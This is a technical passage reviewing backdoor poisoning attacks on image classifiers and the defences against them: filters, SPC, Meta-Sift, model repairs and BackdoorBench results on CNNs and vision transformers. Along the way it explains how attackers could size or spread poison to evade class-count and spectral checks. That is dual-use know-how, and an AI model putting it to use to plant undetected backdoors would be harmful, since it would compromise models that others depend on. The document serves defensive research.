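Whether poison is a minority of the target class depends on how many classes the dataset has. Suppose a dataset has $n$ images in $K$ equal classes, and a dirty-label attacker takes a share $\varepsilon$ of all images from other classes and relabels them as the target. The target class then contains $n/K$ genuine images and $\varepsilon n$ poisoned ones, so poison's share of the class is

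$$s = \frac{\varepsilon n}{\varepsilon n + n/K} = \frac{\varepsilon K}{1 + \varepsilon K}.$$

Regardless of dataset size, poisoned images become the majority of the target class once the poisoning rate exceeds $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This threshold is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet-1K.

The table shows this for a poisoning rate of 1%. The last two columns give the squared distance from each group's average to the class average, with the distance between the two group averages set to 1. If $v$ points from one group to the other, these values are roughly the spectral scores.

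| Dataset | Poisoned images | Genuine images in target class | Poison's share of the class | Score of genuine images | Score of poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 5,000 | 9% | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 | 500 | 67% | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet-1K | about 12,800 | about 1,280 | 91% | 0.83 | 0.01 |

In the example with eleven images, the ten genuine images and one poisoned image correspond to CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%. For ImageNet-1K at the same rate, the numbers swap, with one genuine image at position 0 and ten poisoned images at position 11. The average is now 10, so the genuine image scores 100 and each poisoned image scores 1, and the filter would remove the genuine image first.

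CIFAR-100 falls exactly between the two. The separation between the groups adds $s(1-s)D^2$ to the variance. This term is greatest when half of the class is poisoned, so the direction $v$ is easiest to find then, but the scores no longer show which group is poisoned.

Activation clustering would have a similar problem. On CIFAR-100, a poisoned class would split into two equal groups, as a clean class does. On ImageNet-1K, the smaller group would contain the genuine images. However, the clusters might still be distinct, and Chen and colleagues suggest showing the defender a mosaic of the images in each. A person would quickly notice thousands of unrelated photographs with the same patch.

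The number of images to remove also becomes unworkable when a dataset has many classes. The spectral signatures defense removes 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class is the target. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, that is 750 of the roughly 5,000 images in each CIFAR-10 class. On CIFAR-100, it would delete all of the roughly 500 images in each of the 99 other classes, along with three-quarters of the target class. On ImageNet-1K, it would require removing about 19,200 images from each class, but classes have at most 1,300 before poisoning.

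This reversal is an inference from the arithmetic, and it assumes that each group is compact. Poisoned ImageNet images could come from 999 different classes, so their features may vary in many directions besides the one that separates them from genuine images. A network might also learn the target class poorly when 91% of the examples in that class are poisoned.

The published results are consistent with the inference but don't test it. The filters worked in experiments where poison was a clear minority of the target class. It made up about 5% or 9% of the class in the CIFAR-10 experiments on spectral signatures, and at most a third in the clustering experiments on digits and traffic signs. A direct test would use one network on CIFAR-100 and raise the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, which would increase poison's share of the target class from 9% to 83%. Abad and colleagues included spectral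 signatures in their 2025 comparison, which covers CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, but they varied other factors along with poison's share of the class.

### Counting the images in each class

An attack that reverses the scores can be obvious from the labels alone. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the ImageNet-1K target class would have about 14,000 images, while no clean class has more than 1,300. On CIFAR-100, the target class would have twice as many images as each of the others. On CIFAR-10, it would grow by 10%, which is suspicious only because the original classes are all exactly the same size.

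To avoid detection by image counts, an attacker could choose the smallest ImageNet-1K class, which has 732 images, and add no more than 568, so that the class is no larger than the largest clean ones. But the poisoning rate would then be only 0.044%, and poison would make up 44% of the class, so the scores would no longer be reversed. Counting images could therefore limit the attacker to the range where spectral signatures has a chance of working.

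Checking class sizes wouldn't catch every attack. Clean-label attacks that alter existing images leave class sizes unchanged. A many-target attack could spread 12,800 poisoned images over all thousand classes, adding about 13 to each. No class would look too large, and only about 1% of each would be poisoned, which makes the poison harder to detect with spectral signatures. Class sizes are also less informative in datasets that were never balanced, such as photographs collected from the web.

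### Brightening the image

Scaled prediction consistency (SPC) doesn't compare images within a class, so it doesn't require poison to be a minority there. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, developed it to detect triggered images sent to a model already in use. The defender multiplies every pixel by several numbers, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cuts off any value above the maximum brightness of 1. The SPC score is the share of brightened copies that get the same label as the original:

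$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{\#\{n \in S : C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\}}{|S|},$$

where $S$ is the set of multipliers and $C(x)$ is the predicted class. If four of five copies keep the label, the score is 0.8. The defender flags images whose score exceeds a chosen threshold.

Multiplying pixel values by 5 turns any pixel with a brightness of 0.2 or more white, so most of a photograph washes out. A black and white patch doesn't change, because 0 stays at 0 and 1 is already the maximum. The trigger can therefore keep the image in the target class after the original object has disappeared. This suggests that SPC would work poorly on MNIST, where clean digits are already mostly black and white.

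In *SCALE-UP*, brightening clean CIFAR-10 images lowered the average confidence in their original labels, but confidence stayed fairly stable for triggered images, whether the trigger was a patch or hidden text. Clean images from some classes kept their labels more often than those from others, so Guo and colleagues adjust the score for the predicted class when a few clean images are available.

*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied scaled prediction consistency (SPC) to training images and found two common errors. SPC brightens an image and gives it a high score, a sign of poisoning, if the model's prediction stays the same. Brightening can destroy a trigger or make it blend into the background, so poisoned images get low scores. Clean images of dark objects can get high scores because the object remains visible.

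Their optimised version looks for the part of the image that contains the trigger. It scores an image +1 for every brightened copy that keeps its label and −1 for every copy that doesn't, then averages the results. A positive average marks the image as suspicious. The method then adjusts a mask so that the suspicious images keep their predictions when only the masked area is visible and brightened, with a penalty for large masks. It rescores all the images using this mask and repeats the process. The defender doesn't need clean images or a hand-picked threshold.

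Pal and colleagues compared both versions on ResNet-18 with 10% of the images poisoned. They also tested STRIP, the image-mixing detector, which needs some clean images. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The "Blend" trigger mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image.

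| Trigger | Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 200 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | SPC | 0.832 | 0.979 | 0.966 |
| BadNets patch | Optimised SPC | 0.951 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| BadNets patch | STRIP | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.868 |
| Blend | SPC | 0.503 | 0.712 | 0.632 |
| Blend | Optimised SPC | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| Blend | STRIP | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.992 |

Both versions of SPC did better on the two larger datasets than on CIFAR-10, while STRIP got worse at finding patches on the ImageNet subset. SPC may have improved because clean predictions are less stable on the larger datasets. A washed-out image can be assigned to any of 200 classes instead of ten, and the networks were only 53% to 62% accurate on clean images, compared with 88% on CIFAR-10. The datasets also differ in resolution and in the number of poisoned images, so this experiment can't identify the cause.

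Optimised SPC also detected images poisoned by Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to mix the latent features of poisoned and clean images. On CIFAR-10, when 0.3% of the training images were poisoned, its AUROC was 0.905, compared with 0.331 for ordinary SPC. It did poorly against DFST, another attack on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.575.

Removing the flagged images may not remove the backdoor, even when the AUROC is high. Pal and colleagues retrained networks on the images that optimised SPC classified as clean.

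| Dataset and trigger | Poison caught | Clean images wrongly flagged | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100% | 15.6% | 100% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 99.9% | 10.4% | 100% | 3.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 100% | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Blend | 97.9% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 32.4% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, BadNets | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, Blend | 93.5% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 89.3% |

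On the ImageNet subset, the filter caught 93.5% of the Blend poison, but the backdoor survived almost intact. The poisoned images it missed amounted to 0.65% of the original dataset. With 200 classes of roughly equal size, the genuine images of the target class made up about 0.5%, so poison was probably still the majority of that class after filtering.

On CIFAR-10, the filter wrongly removed 15.6% of the clean images along with the BadNets poison, which lowered clean accuracy from 88.4% to 81.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, it wrongly removed far fewer clean images, and accuracy rose by about one point.

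Counting the images in each class would have caught the dirty-label attacks on the two larger datasets. At a rate of 10% with 200 classes, the target class has 20 poisoned images for every genuine one, so it is 95% poison. These results show that optimised SPC can work when poison dominates a class, but not how well it would find an attack small enough to avoid attention. Pal and colleagues also tested a rate of 5%, at which poison would still be 91% of the class.

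### Looking for clean images instead

Many defences need a small set of clean images. A random sample of a poisoned dataset is unsuitable because, at a poisoning rate of 1%, a sample of 2,500 images would contain about 25 poisoned ones. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces Meta-Sift, a method designed to find images that are almost certainly clean and leave the rest unclassified.

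Meta-Sift relies on the fact that a network trained only on clean images makes large errors on poisoned ones. For example, it classifies a frog with a trigger as a frog, which doesn't match the poisoned label "truck". But the defender doesn't yet have clean images to train on, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight, trains a network on the weighted images, then changes the weights according to how well that network predicts the labels. A second, smaller network sets the weights. Training takes two passes through the data, and sifting takes minutes.

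Zeng and colleagues found that Meta-Sift could reliably select about 5% of a dataset as clean across the datasets and attacks they tested. If spread evenly across classes, this would be 250 images per class on CIFAR-10, 25 on CIFAR-100 and about 64 on ImageNet-1K. But the selection might be uneven. At a 1% poisoning rate on ImageNet-1K, only one in eleven images in the target class is genuine, so clean examples may be hardest to find in that class.

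Selecting a few clean images is also easier than finding all the poison. In an example from Pal and colleagues, a dataset has 45,000 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones, so a method can select 10% of the clean images and leave out the other 90%. In their test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a BadNets patch, Meta-Sift was accurate when it selected a small share of the clean images, but it included more poison when it had to select 80% to 100% of them.

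### Comparing features with a second classifier

A defender who has clean images can use them to look for unusual features or unusual responses to ordinary features. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (Fu, Veldanda and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that looks for both. Like SCALE-UP, it checks images sent to a trained model, but a defender could also run it on suspicious training images.

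Fu and colleagues' detector keeps the backdoored network's feature layers and adds two checks. The first measures the overall size of an image's latent features in three ways and flags the image if the results don't resemble those of clean images from any class. The second uses a new classifier trained only on the latent features of clean images, so it shouldn't have learned to connect the trigger with the target class. The detector also flags an image if this classifier and the original one predict different classes.

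The table shows one trigger for each dataset. Clean accuracy after the defence counts a clean image as an error if the detector flags it.

| Dataset | Network | Clean images per class | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two convolutional layers | 500 | 95.1% to 7.6% | 97.2% to 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 500 | 99.8% to 0.1% | 88.5% to 84.4% |
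| German traffic signs | Small convolutional network | about 116 | 97.4% to 1.5% | 96.5% to 94.9% |
| YouTube Face | Small convolutional network | 9 | 99.9% to 0.2% | 97.7% to 88.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | DenseNet-121 | 25 | 99.99% to 12% | 72% to 63% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the method can still work on a large, complex dataset, but that having many classes lowers clean accuracy by leaving few clean images per class. The YouTube Face results support this explanation, since halving the number of clean images, with the same network and trigger, cut accuracy after the defence from 88% to 76%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell by four points despite 500 clean images per class, so other factors matter too.

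The ImageNet-1K test used one trigger, a red square, and its new classifier had a single layer instead of the two hidden layers used elsewhere, so the higher remaining ASR may not be due to the dataset. The choice of trigger made an even larger difference on traffic signs, where a colour filter over the whole image still had an ASR of 69.6% after the defence. Adding noisy copies of the clean images when training the detector reduced this to 7.8%.

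A loss of nine points in clean accuracy means that the detector flags at least 9% of clean images, which would be a problem for a defender cleaning ImageNet-1K. If it performed equally well on the training set, with 1% of the images poisoned, it would catch about 11,300 poisoned images and wrongly flag at least 114,000 clean ones.

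## Model repair across convolutional networks and vision transformers

A defender who finds a backdoor in a network can try to remove it without training a new network. Most repairs need only a small set of clean images, and the defender doesn't have to know the trigger. But each repair depends on an assumption about how networks store backdoors, which may hold for one network or dataset but not another.

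### How five repairs work

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues training on clean images. These images contain no trigger, so they never contradict the backdoor. In the single-layer digit classifier, fine-tuning would leave the backdoor almost untouched because the corner pixel is dark in every clean digit. In a deep network, however, the layers that carry the trigger's signal also process ordinary images, so adjusting them can disrupt that signal. This works only if the clean images change the weights enough. If the network already classifies those images almost perfectly, its errors are tiny and the weights hardly change.

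Fine-pruning removes part of the network before fine-tuning the rest. The defender runs $N$ clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron $j$ in a late layer,

$$\bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_j(x_i),$$

then switches off neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount. The assumption is that the trigger uses neurons that are idle on clean images. Gu and colleagues found neurons like this in their traffic-sign network. But a small network, or one with many classes to distinguish, may have few idle neurons, and a trigger can also share neurons with ordinary features.

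Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the network. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, for a few passes, then trains the other copy, the student, to respond to clean images in the same places as the teacher. For a layer whose output has value $F_{cuv}$ in channel $c$ at position $(u,v)$, the map of responses is

$$A_{uv} = \sum_c |F_{cuv}|^2.$$

If three channels have values of 0, 1 and 3 at some position, the map's value there is 0² + 1² + 3² = 10. Training penalises differences between the student's maps and the teacher's after both are scaled to the same overall size. These maps are unrelated to the attention mechanism in transformers. NAD depends on the teacher being cleaner than the student. If fine-tuning fails on a particular network, the student is trained to match a poor teacher.

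Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) searches for something that acts like the trigger and trains the network to resist it:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner search looks for one small change $\delta$ that causes the largest errors when added to all the clean images. The outer step adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that the network still gives the correct labels $y_i$ when $\delta$ is added. I-BAU assumes that $\delta$ will resemble the trigger. On a 224×224 colour image, $\delta$ has 150,528 values, compared with 3,072 on CIFAR-10, and the search may find a natural weakness of the network instead. Like Neural Cleanse, I-BAU is poorly suited to warps like WaNet's.

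Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) works during training, so it needs the poisoned dataset but no separate set of clean images. It assumes that a network learns poisoned images faster than clean ones. In the first stage, training pushes an image's error back up whenever it falls below a threshold. This is meant to keep the errors of clean images near the threshold, while poisoned images are so easy to learn that their errors fall further anyway. ABL then sets aside the images with the smallest errors, usually 1% of the dataset, and trains the network on the rest. Finally, it trains the network to misclassify the images it set aside.

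On CIFAR-10, ABL sets aside 500 images. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, only 50 images are poisoned, so at least 450 of the 500 must be clean even if the method works perfectly.

*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) compares several repairs on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned by a BadNets patch. The network is PreAct-ResNet18, a version of ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution instead of after. Neural Cleanse here means training the network to ignore the reconstructed trigger.

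| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.0% | 1.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 91.3% | 57.1% |
| NAD | 89.9% | 2.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 89.1% | 1.3% |

Fine-pruning did much worse than fine-tuning alone, even though it ends with fine-tuning. It was also the only repair that barely reduced clean accuracy, which may mean it changed the remaining weights less.

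### BackdoorBench

To make such results easier to compare, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran 12 attacks against 16 defences, including all five repairs. It used poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. The four networks were PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19 with batch normalisation, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network that borrows some design choices from transformers.

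*BackdoorBench* reports 11,492 attack-defence evaluations. Every combination would make 15,360, so about a quarter are missing. Some combinations are impossible, since a clean-label attack can't poison 10% of a dataset with 100 equal classes. Three of the defences also use information from batch-normalisation layers, which ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-tiny don't have in their standard forms. The peer-reviewed version, published in August 2025, gives the same total.

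The 2022 edition of *BackdoorBench* covers eight attacks, nine defences and five convolutional networks. Its 8,000 evaluations include runs without a defence. TrojanZoo, another benchmark from 2022, has eight attacks and 14 defences. Its analyses cover topics such as the effects of trigger size, trigger transparency and data complexity, and whether backdoors survive transfer to other tasks.

In the 2022 edition, the researchers took settings from the original papers, or looked for settings that reproduced the published results, and generally kept them for other networks and datasets instead of tuning each method separately for each combination. This avoids favouring a method through extra tuning, but a repair may then fail because its settings are wrong for a new network, even if its basic assumption is sound.

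Wu and colleagues rate each defence by how much it lowers ASR and how much clean accuracy it costs:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{1 + \max(0,\ \text{fall in ASR}) - \max(0,\ \text{fall in clean accuracy})}{2}.$$

The defence effectiveness rate (DER) is 0.5 for a defence that changes nothing and 1 for one that removes a fully effective backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, fine-tuning scores 0.96 and fine-pruning 0.69. A model whose clean accuracy has collapsed scores poorly even with an ASR of zero.

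Wu and colleagues also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. A repair can stop the model from predicting the target class without making it predict the true class again.

All of these measures use only the attacker's own trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) argues that a repaired network can stop responding to the original trigger but keep the backdoor, which a different trigger can then activate. Its experiments search for such triggers in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. If the argument is right, a low ASR after repair may overstate how much of the backdoor is gone.

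### From CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet

With PreAct-ResNet18 and 5% of the images poisoned, Wu and colleagues found that most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. In an earlier draft of *BackdoorBench*, they highlighted adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which worked very well on the three datasets of smaller images but much less well on Tiny ImageNet. ANP makes small, harmful changes to each neuron's weights and removes the neurons most sensitive to them.

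The table shows two other conditions that changed with the dataset: the clean accuracy of networks trained without poison, and the number of clean images per class if a repair uses 5% of the training set.

| Dataset | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 with batch normalisation | ConvNeXt-tiny | ViT-B/16 | Clean images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.4% | 96.6% | 250 |
| German traffic signs | 98.1% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 98.8% | about 46 |
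| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 66.5% | 73.5% | 84.6% | 25 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.8% | 44.9% | 66.1% | 77.0% | 25 |

Repairs were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, but CIFAR-100 has just as few clean images per class and didn't show the same drop, so a lack of clean images alone probably doesn't explain it. The larger images, the 200 classes or the less accurate network may matter more. The training schedule and the size of the BadNets patch also changed, so these results don't show which of these differences weakened the repairs.

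Robust accuracy followed the number of classes more closely. After a perfect repair of a perfect classifier, ASR would be 0% and robust accuracy 100%. In general, the further their sum falls below 100%, the more triggered images the network assigns to wrong classes other than the target. This shortfall was smallest on CIFAR-10 and increased on the traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in that order.

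Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, because a network with more classes has more possible wrong answers. But even a perfect repair would leave a shortfall of about 42 points on Tiny ImageNet, because PreAct-ResNet18 misclassifies about 42% of the clean images. Clean accuracy can't explain the whole ranking, since the network was more accurate on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10 but recovered less well.

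ABL was an exception to the general decline. In the supplement to the 2022 edition, it was very effective on Tiny ImageNet against every attack tested. But ABL was also one of the methods whose settings were changed for that dataset. Its first two stages ran for twice as many passes as on the other datasets, and the stage that unlearns the suspicious images ran for four passes instead of 20.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two filters that search the training data, were less affected by the dataset, but the earlier draft describes both as quite ineffective on all four datasets. At a poisoning rate of 5%, poison makes up about 91% of the target class on Tiny ImageNet, so poor results are expected there. On CIFAR-10 it makes up only a third, so too much poison in the class can't be the only reason these filters did badly.

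The supplement also tests two attacks on ImageNet-1K, without any defence. The attacks poison only 0.1% of the images, to keep poisoned images from greatly outnumbering the genuine images in the target class. The network is PreAct-ResNet18 on both datasets, which gives an unusual chance to compare poisoning rate with poison count.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | ASR, BadNets patch | ASR, Blend |
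|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 50 | 1.2% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 250 | 50.1% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 500 | 74.7% | 94.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.1% | about 1,280 | 75.9% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2,500 | 88.7% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 5,000 | 95.0% | 99.9% |

Both attacks worked far better on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-10 at the same 0.1% poisoning rate. However, the ImageNet-1K results fall between the CIFAR-10 results when sorted by the number of poisoned images. For these dirty-label attacks, that number predicts ASR much better than the poisoning rate does. The match may be partly due to chance, since there is only one ImageNet-1K result for each trigger and the patch may have covered a different share of the image.

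### From one convolutional network to another

ABL shows the clearest difference between networks in BackdoorBench, which tests it in the supplement on PreAct-ResNet18 and on VGG-19 without batch normalisation. The CIFAR-10 results appear to use a 10% poisoning rate. The Input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image and requires control of the training process.

| Dataset and attack | Network | ASR before and after ABL | Clean accuracy before and after ABL |
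|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3×3 BadNets patch | PreAct-ResNet18 | 95.0% to 0.0% | 91.3% to 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 3×3 BadNets patch | VGG-19 | 95.8% to 90.5% | 88.8% to 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, SIG stripes | PreAct-ResNet18 | 97.2% to 0.0% | 84.5% to 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10, SIG stripes | VGG-19 | 99.5% to 99.2% | 82.2% to 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Input-aware | PreAct-ResNet18 | 89.2% to 93.3% | 90.9% to 78.6% |
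| CIFAR-10, Input-aware | VGG-19 | 96.8% to 92.1% | 88.5% to 88.2% |
| Traffic signs, 3×3 BadNets patch | PreAct-ResNet18 | 94.8% to 0.0% | 97.6% to 93.8% |
| Traffic signs, 3×3 BadNets patch | VGG-19 | 94.5% to 42.8% | 96.1% to 70.2% |

On CIFAR-10, ABL removed both the patch and stripe triggers from PreAct-ResNet18, but removing the stripes greatly reduced accuracy. It had little effect on either trigger in VGG-19. The dataset, triggers and ABL settings were the same for both networks, so the difference must come from the networks or how they train.

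Tuning ABL didn't repair VGG-19. For the traffic-sign patch, four of the five thresholds Wu and colleagues tried collapsed the model, leaving a clean accuracy of 0.48% and an ASR of 100%. The target class makes up about 0.48% of the test images, so a model that assigned every image to that class would get this result. Collapse can therefore raise ASR as well as lower it.

VGG's architecture may not be the cause. Another defence, which first trains the network's feature layers without labels, was unstable on VGG-19 without batch normalisation but stable with it. The supplement doesn't include the same comparison for ABL. The 2022 edition used VGG-19 without batch normalisation and the 2024 edition used VGG-19 with it, so their VGG results aren't directly comparable.

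ABL's assumption can also fail on a network where the method sometimes works. In the 2024 edition, PreAct-ResNet18 learned most poisoned CIFAR-10 images faster than clean ones, but learned those with a BadNets patch more slowly. Wu and colleagues suspect that the random changes made to images during training interfere with such a small patch. According to the supplement, at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, the network often "forgot" poisoned images more frequently than clean ones, classifying them as labelled in one pass through the data and differently in the next. A dirty-label attacker would probably use these low rates on a dataset with many classes.

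Architecture also affected the attacks. In the 2022 edition, several attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, failed to backdoor EfficientNet-B3 on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. Like AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet, EfficientNet-B3 resisted backdoors but also learned the ordinary task poorly. Its clean accuracy was only 65%, while the other four networks had between 84% and 94%.

The most effective repair also varied by architecture. At the same poisoning rate, fine-tuning worked best on MobileNetV3-Large, while Neural Cleanse and ANP removed most backdoors from DenseNet-161. Most defences failed on PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19. The paper names ANP as the exception for both, but its supplement gives no ANP results for VGG-19 because the method isn't suited to networks without batch normalisation.

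In the 2024 edition, Wu and colleagues suggest that skip connections strengthen backdoors. VGG-19 generally had a lower ASR than PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-tiny for SSBA, WaNet and another subtle attack, although the BadNets patch worked especially well on it. They also found the images that activated each neuron most strongly and calculated what share were poisoned. The highest share in each layer was fairly stable in the two networks with skip connections but varied widely in VGG-19, where it was sometimes low even in the last layers.

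This is a plausible account of how a faint trigger's signal could get lost in VGG-19, but it isn't strong evidence about skip connections, because the three networks differ in many other ways. The low shares may also be a result of the failed attack rather than its cause, since a network that hasn't learned a backdoor will have few neurons that respond to the trigger.

### When more poison makes repair easier

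A backdoor can become easier to remove when more of the training data is poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, Wu and colleagues found that the attack success rate after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse tended to rise with the poisoning rate at first, then fall sharply at the highest rates. The pattern also appeared when they repeated the tests with five random seeds, though Neural Cleanse's results varied a lot because it didn't always detect the backdoor.

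They explain this with the clean-label attack CLBD. Before repair, the network trained at a 5% poisoning rate correctly classified 99% of the clean images used for fine-tuning, but the one trained at 10% classified only 92% correctly. Fine-tuning therefore had more errors to correct in the second network, so it changed the weights more and disrupted the backdoor.

Other repairs benefited from a higher poisoning rate in different ways. In the CLBD experiment, ABL set aside 500 suspicious images. At a 5% poisoning rate, none of them was poisoned, but at 10%, all 500 were. Against the SIG stripes, ANP pruned 328 neurons at 5% and 466 at 10%.

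However, CLBD and SIG are both clean-label attacks, so a poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 means that they poison every image in the target class, leaving no clean images of that class in the training set. If the network then misclassified about 70% of the class, its accuracy would fall by seven points, the difference between 99% and 92%. Fine-tuning on clean images would train the network to recognize that class without a trigger, which would probably require large changes to the weights.

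Using up the target class in this way can't explain the whole pattern. When NAD repaired VGG-19 and MobileNetV3-Large, ASR for the dirty-label BadNets attack also rose and then fell as the poisoning rate increased. On DenseNet-161, it kept rising, so the effect depends on the network as well as the attack.

ASR still mostly rose with the poisoning rate after defences that filter the training data, such as activation clustering and spectral signatures, because a filter that misses a fixed share of the poisoned images leaves more of them behind when the poisoning rate is higher.

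On datasets with many classes, clean-label attackers are unlikely to poison enough of the training data to make their backdoors easier to remove, because the size of the target class limits their poisoning rate.

### BackdoorBench's first test on a vision transformer

The supplement to the 2022 edition also reports tests on ViT-B/16. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained version on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. They added the triggers before enlarging the images to 224×224 pixels, so a 3×3 patch grew to 21×21. In the bottom right corner, a patch of this size covers all of one of the 196 squares the transformer divides the image into, and parts of three others. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

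| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.6%, 94.1% | 42.0%, 8.8% | 36.1%, 11.1% | 10.0%, 0.0% |
| Blend | 96.5%, 99.7% | 41.4%, 7.2% | 44.9%, 3.9% | 96.9%, 99.8% |
| CLBD | 86.9%, 99.8% | 33.0%, 16.4% | 40.7%, 11.2% | 87.3%, 99.8% |
| SIG | 87.0%, 92.6% | 44.5%, 0.8% | 87.0%, 92.6% | 87.6%, 86.5% |
| SSBA | 96.3%, 97.6% | 45.4%, 7.6% | 46.2%, 8.2% | 96.8%, 98.2% |
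| Input-aware | 92.1%, 96.3% | 89.6%, 25.1% | 43.1%, 7.8% | 96.7%, 93.2% |

The low ASRs after fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse are misleading because most of these networks lost more than half their clean accuracy. Fine-tuning against BadNets has a DER of 0.66, compared with 0.96 on PreAct-ResNet18. ABL left five of the six backdoors almost intact. Against BadNets, it produced a collapsed model with exactly the same scores as a network that assigns every image to one non-target class.

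Wu and colleagues conclude that defences that work on convolutional networks may not suit transformers. The results fit this, but an equally likely explanation is that the study used the same settings for transformers as for convolutional networks. Training steps suited to a network trained from scratch can be large enough to destroy what a transformer learned in pretraining. With gentler training, 2,500 clean images would probably be enough to keep a pretrained transformer above 42% on CIFAR-10. Pretraining may also explain ABL's failure, since a network that already has good features can learn clean images almost as quickly as poisoned ones.

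The clean accuracies before repair also support the idea that clean-label attacks left few or no clean training images in the target class. An unpoisoned ViT-B/16 was 96.6% accurate, but CLBD and SIG lowered this to about 87%. The loss is close to the ten points a model would lose by misclassifying every image in one of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

Abad and colleagues' 2025 experiments test repairs on the same transformer with ImageNet-1K as well as smaller datasets.

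### Defences designed for transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into squares, and some researchers have tried to use this to find and block the trigger. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) found that methods for explaining a network's decisions highlighted the trigger in vision transformers but not in convolutional networks. Their defence covers the highlighted part of each test image and then classifies the image again, which greatly reduced ASR. The defence doesn't repair the network, so the backdoor stays in place.

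A follow-up study, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024), tested BadNets, WaNet and the hidden-trigger attack HTBD on ImageNet. Its supplement measures how well the highlighted block matches the trigger by intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, which ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (an exact match). The last column converts each score into the share of the trigger that the block would cover if both were the same size.

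| Network | Overlap score | Share of the trigger covered |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 64% |
| VGG-16 | 0.19 | 32% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.039 | 8% |

The scores are averages over ten pairs of source and target classes. The gap between the transformer and the two ResNets is large, but the convolutional networks also differ, and VGG-16's score is almost five times ResNet-50's.

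In Abad and colleagues' Grad-CAM results from 2023, by contrast, the highlighted area moved to the patch in three of their four convolutional networks. The studies used different images and triggers, and perhaps different explanation methods, so the failure to find triggers in convolutional networks may not be general. Covering part of the image should also do little against triggers such as WaNet's warp, which have no single location.

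Doan and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, likewise found that transformers are "quite vulnerable" to existing attacks. Their defence drops or shuffles some of the squares before the transformer receives their positions, then checks how the prediction changes, which differs between clean and triggered images. Dropping squares can remove part of a patch trigger while leaving enough of the object to recognise, and shuffling them breaks up a pattern that extends over the whole image.

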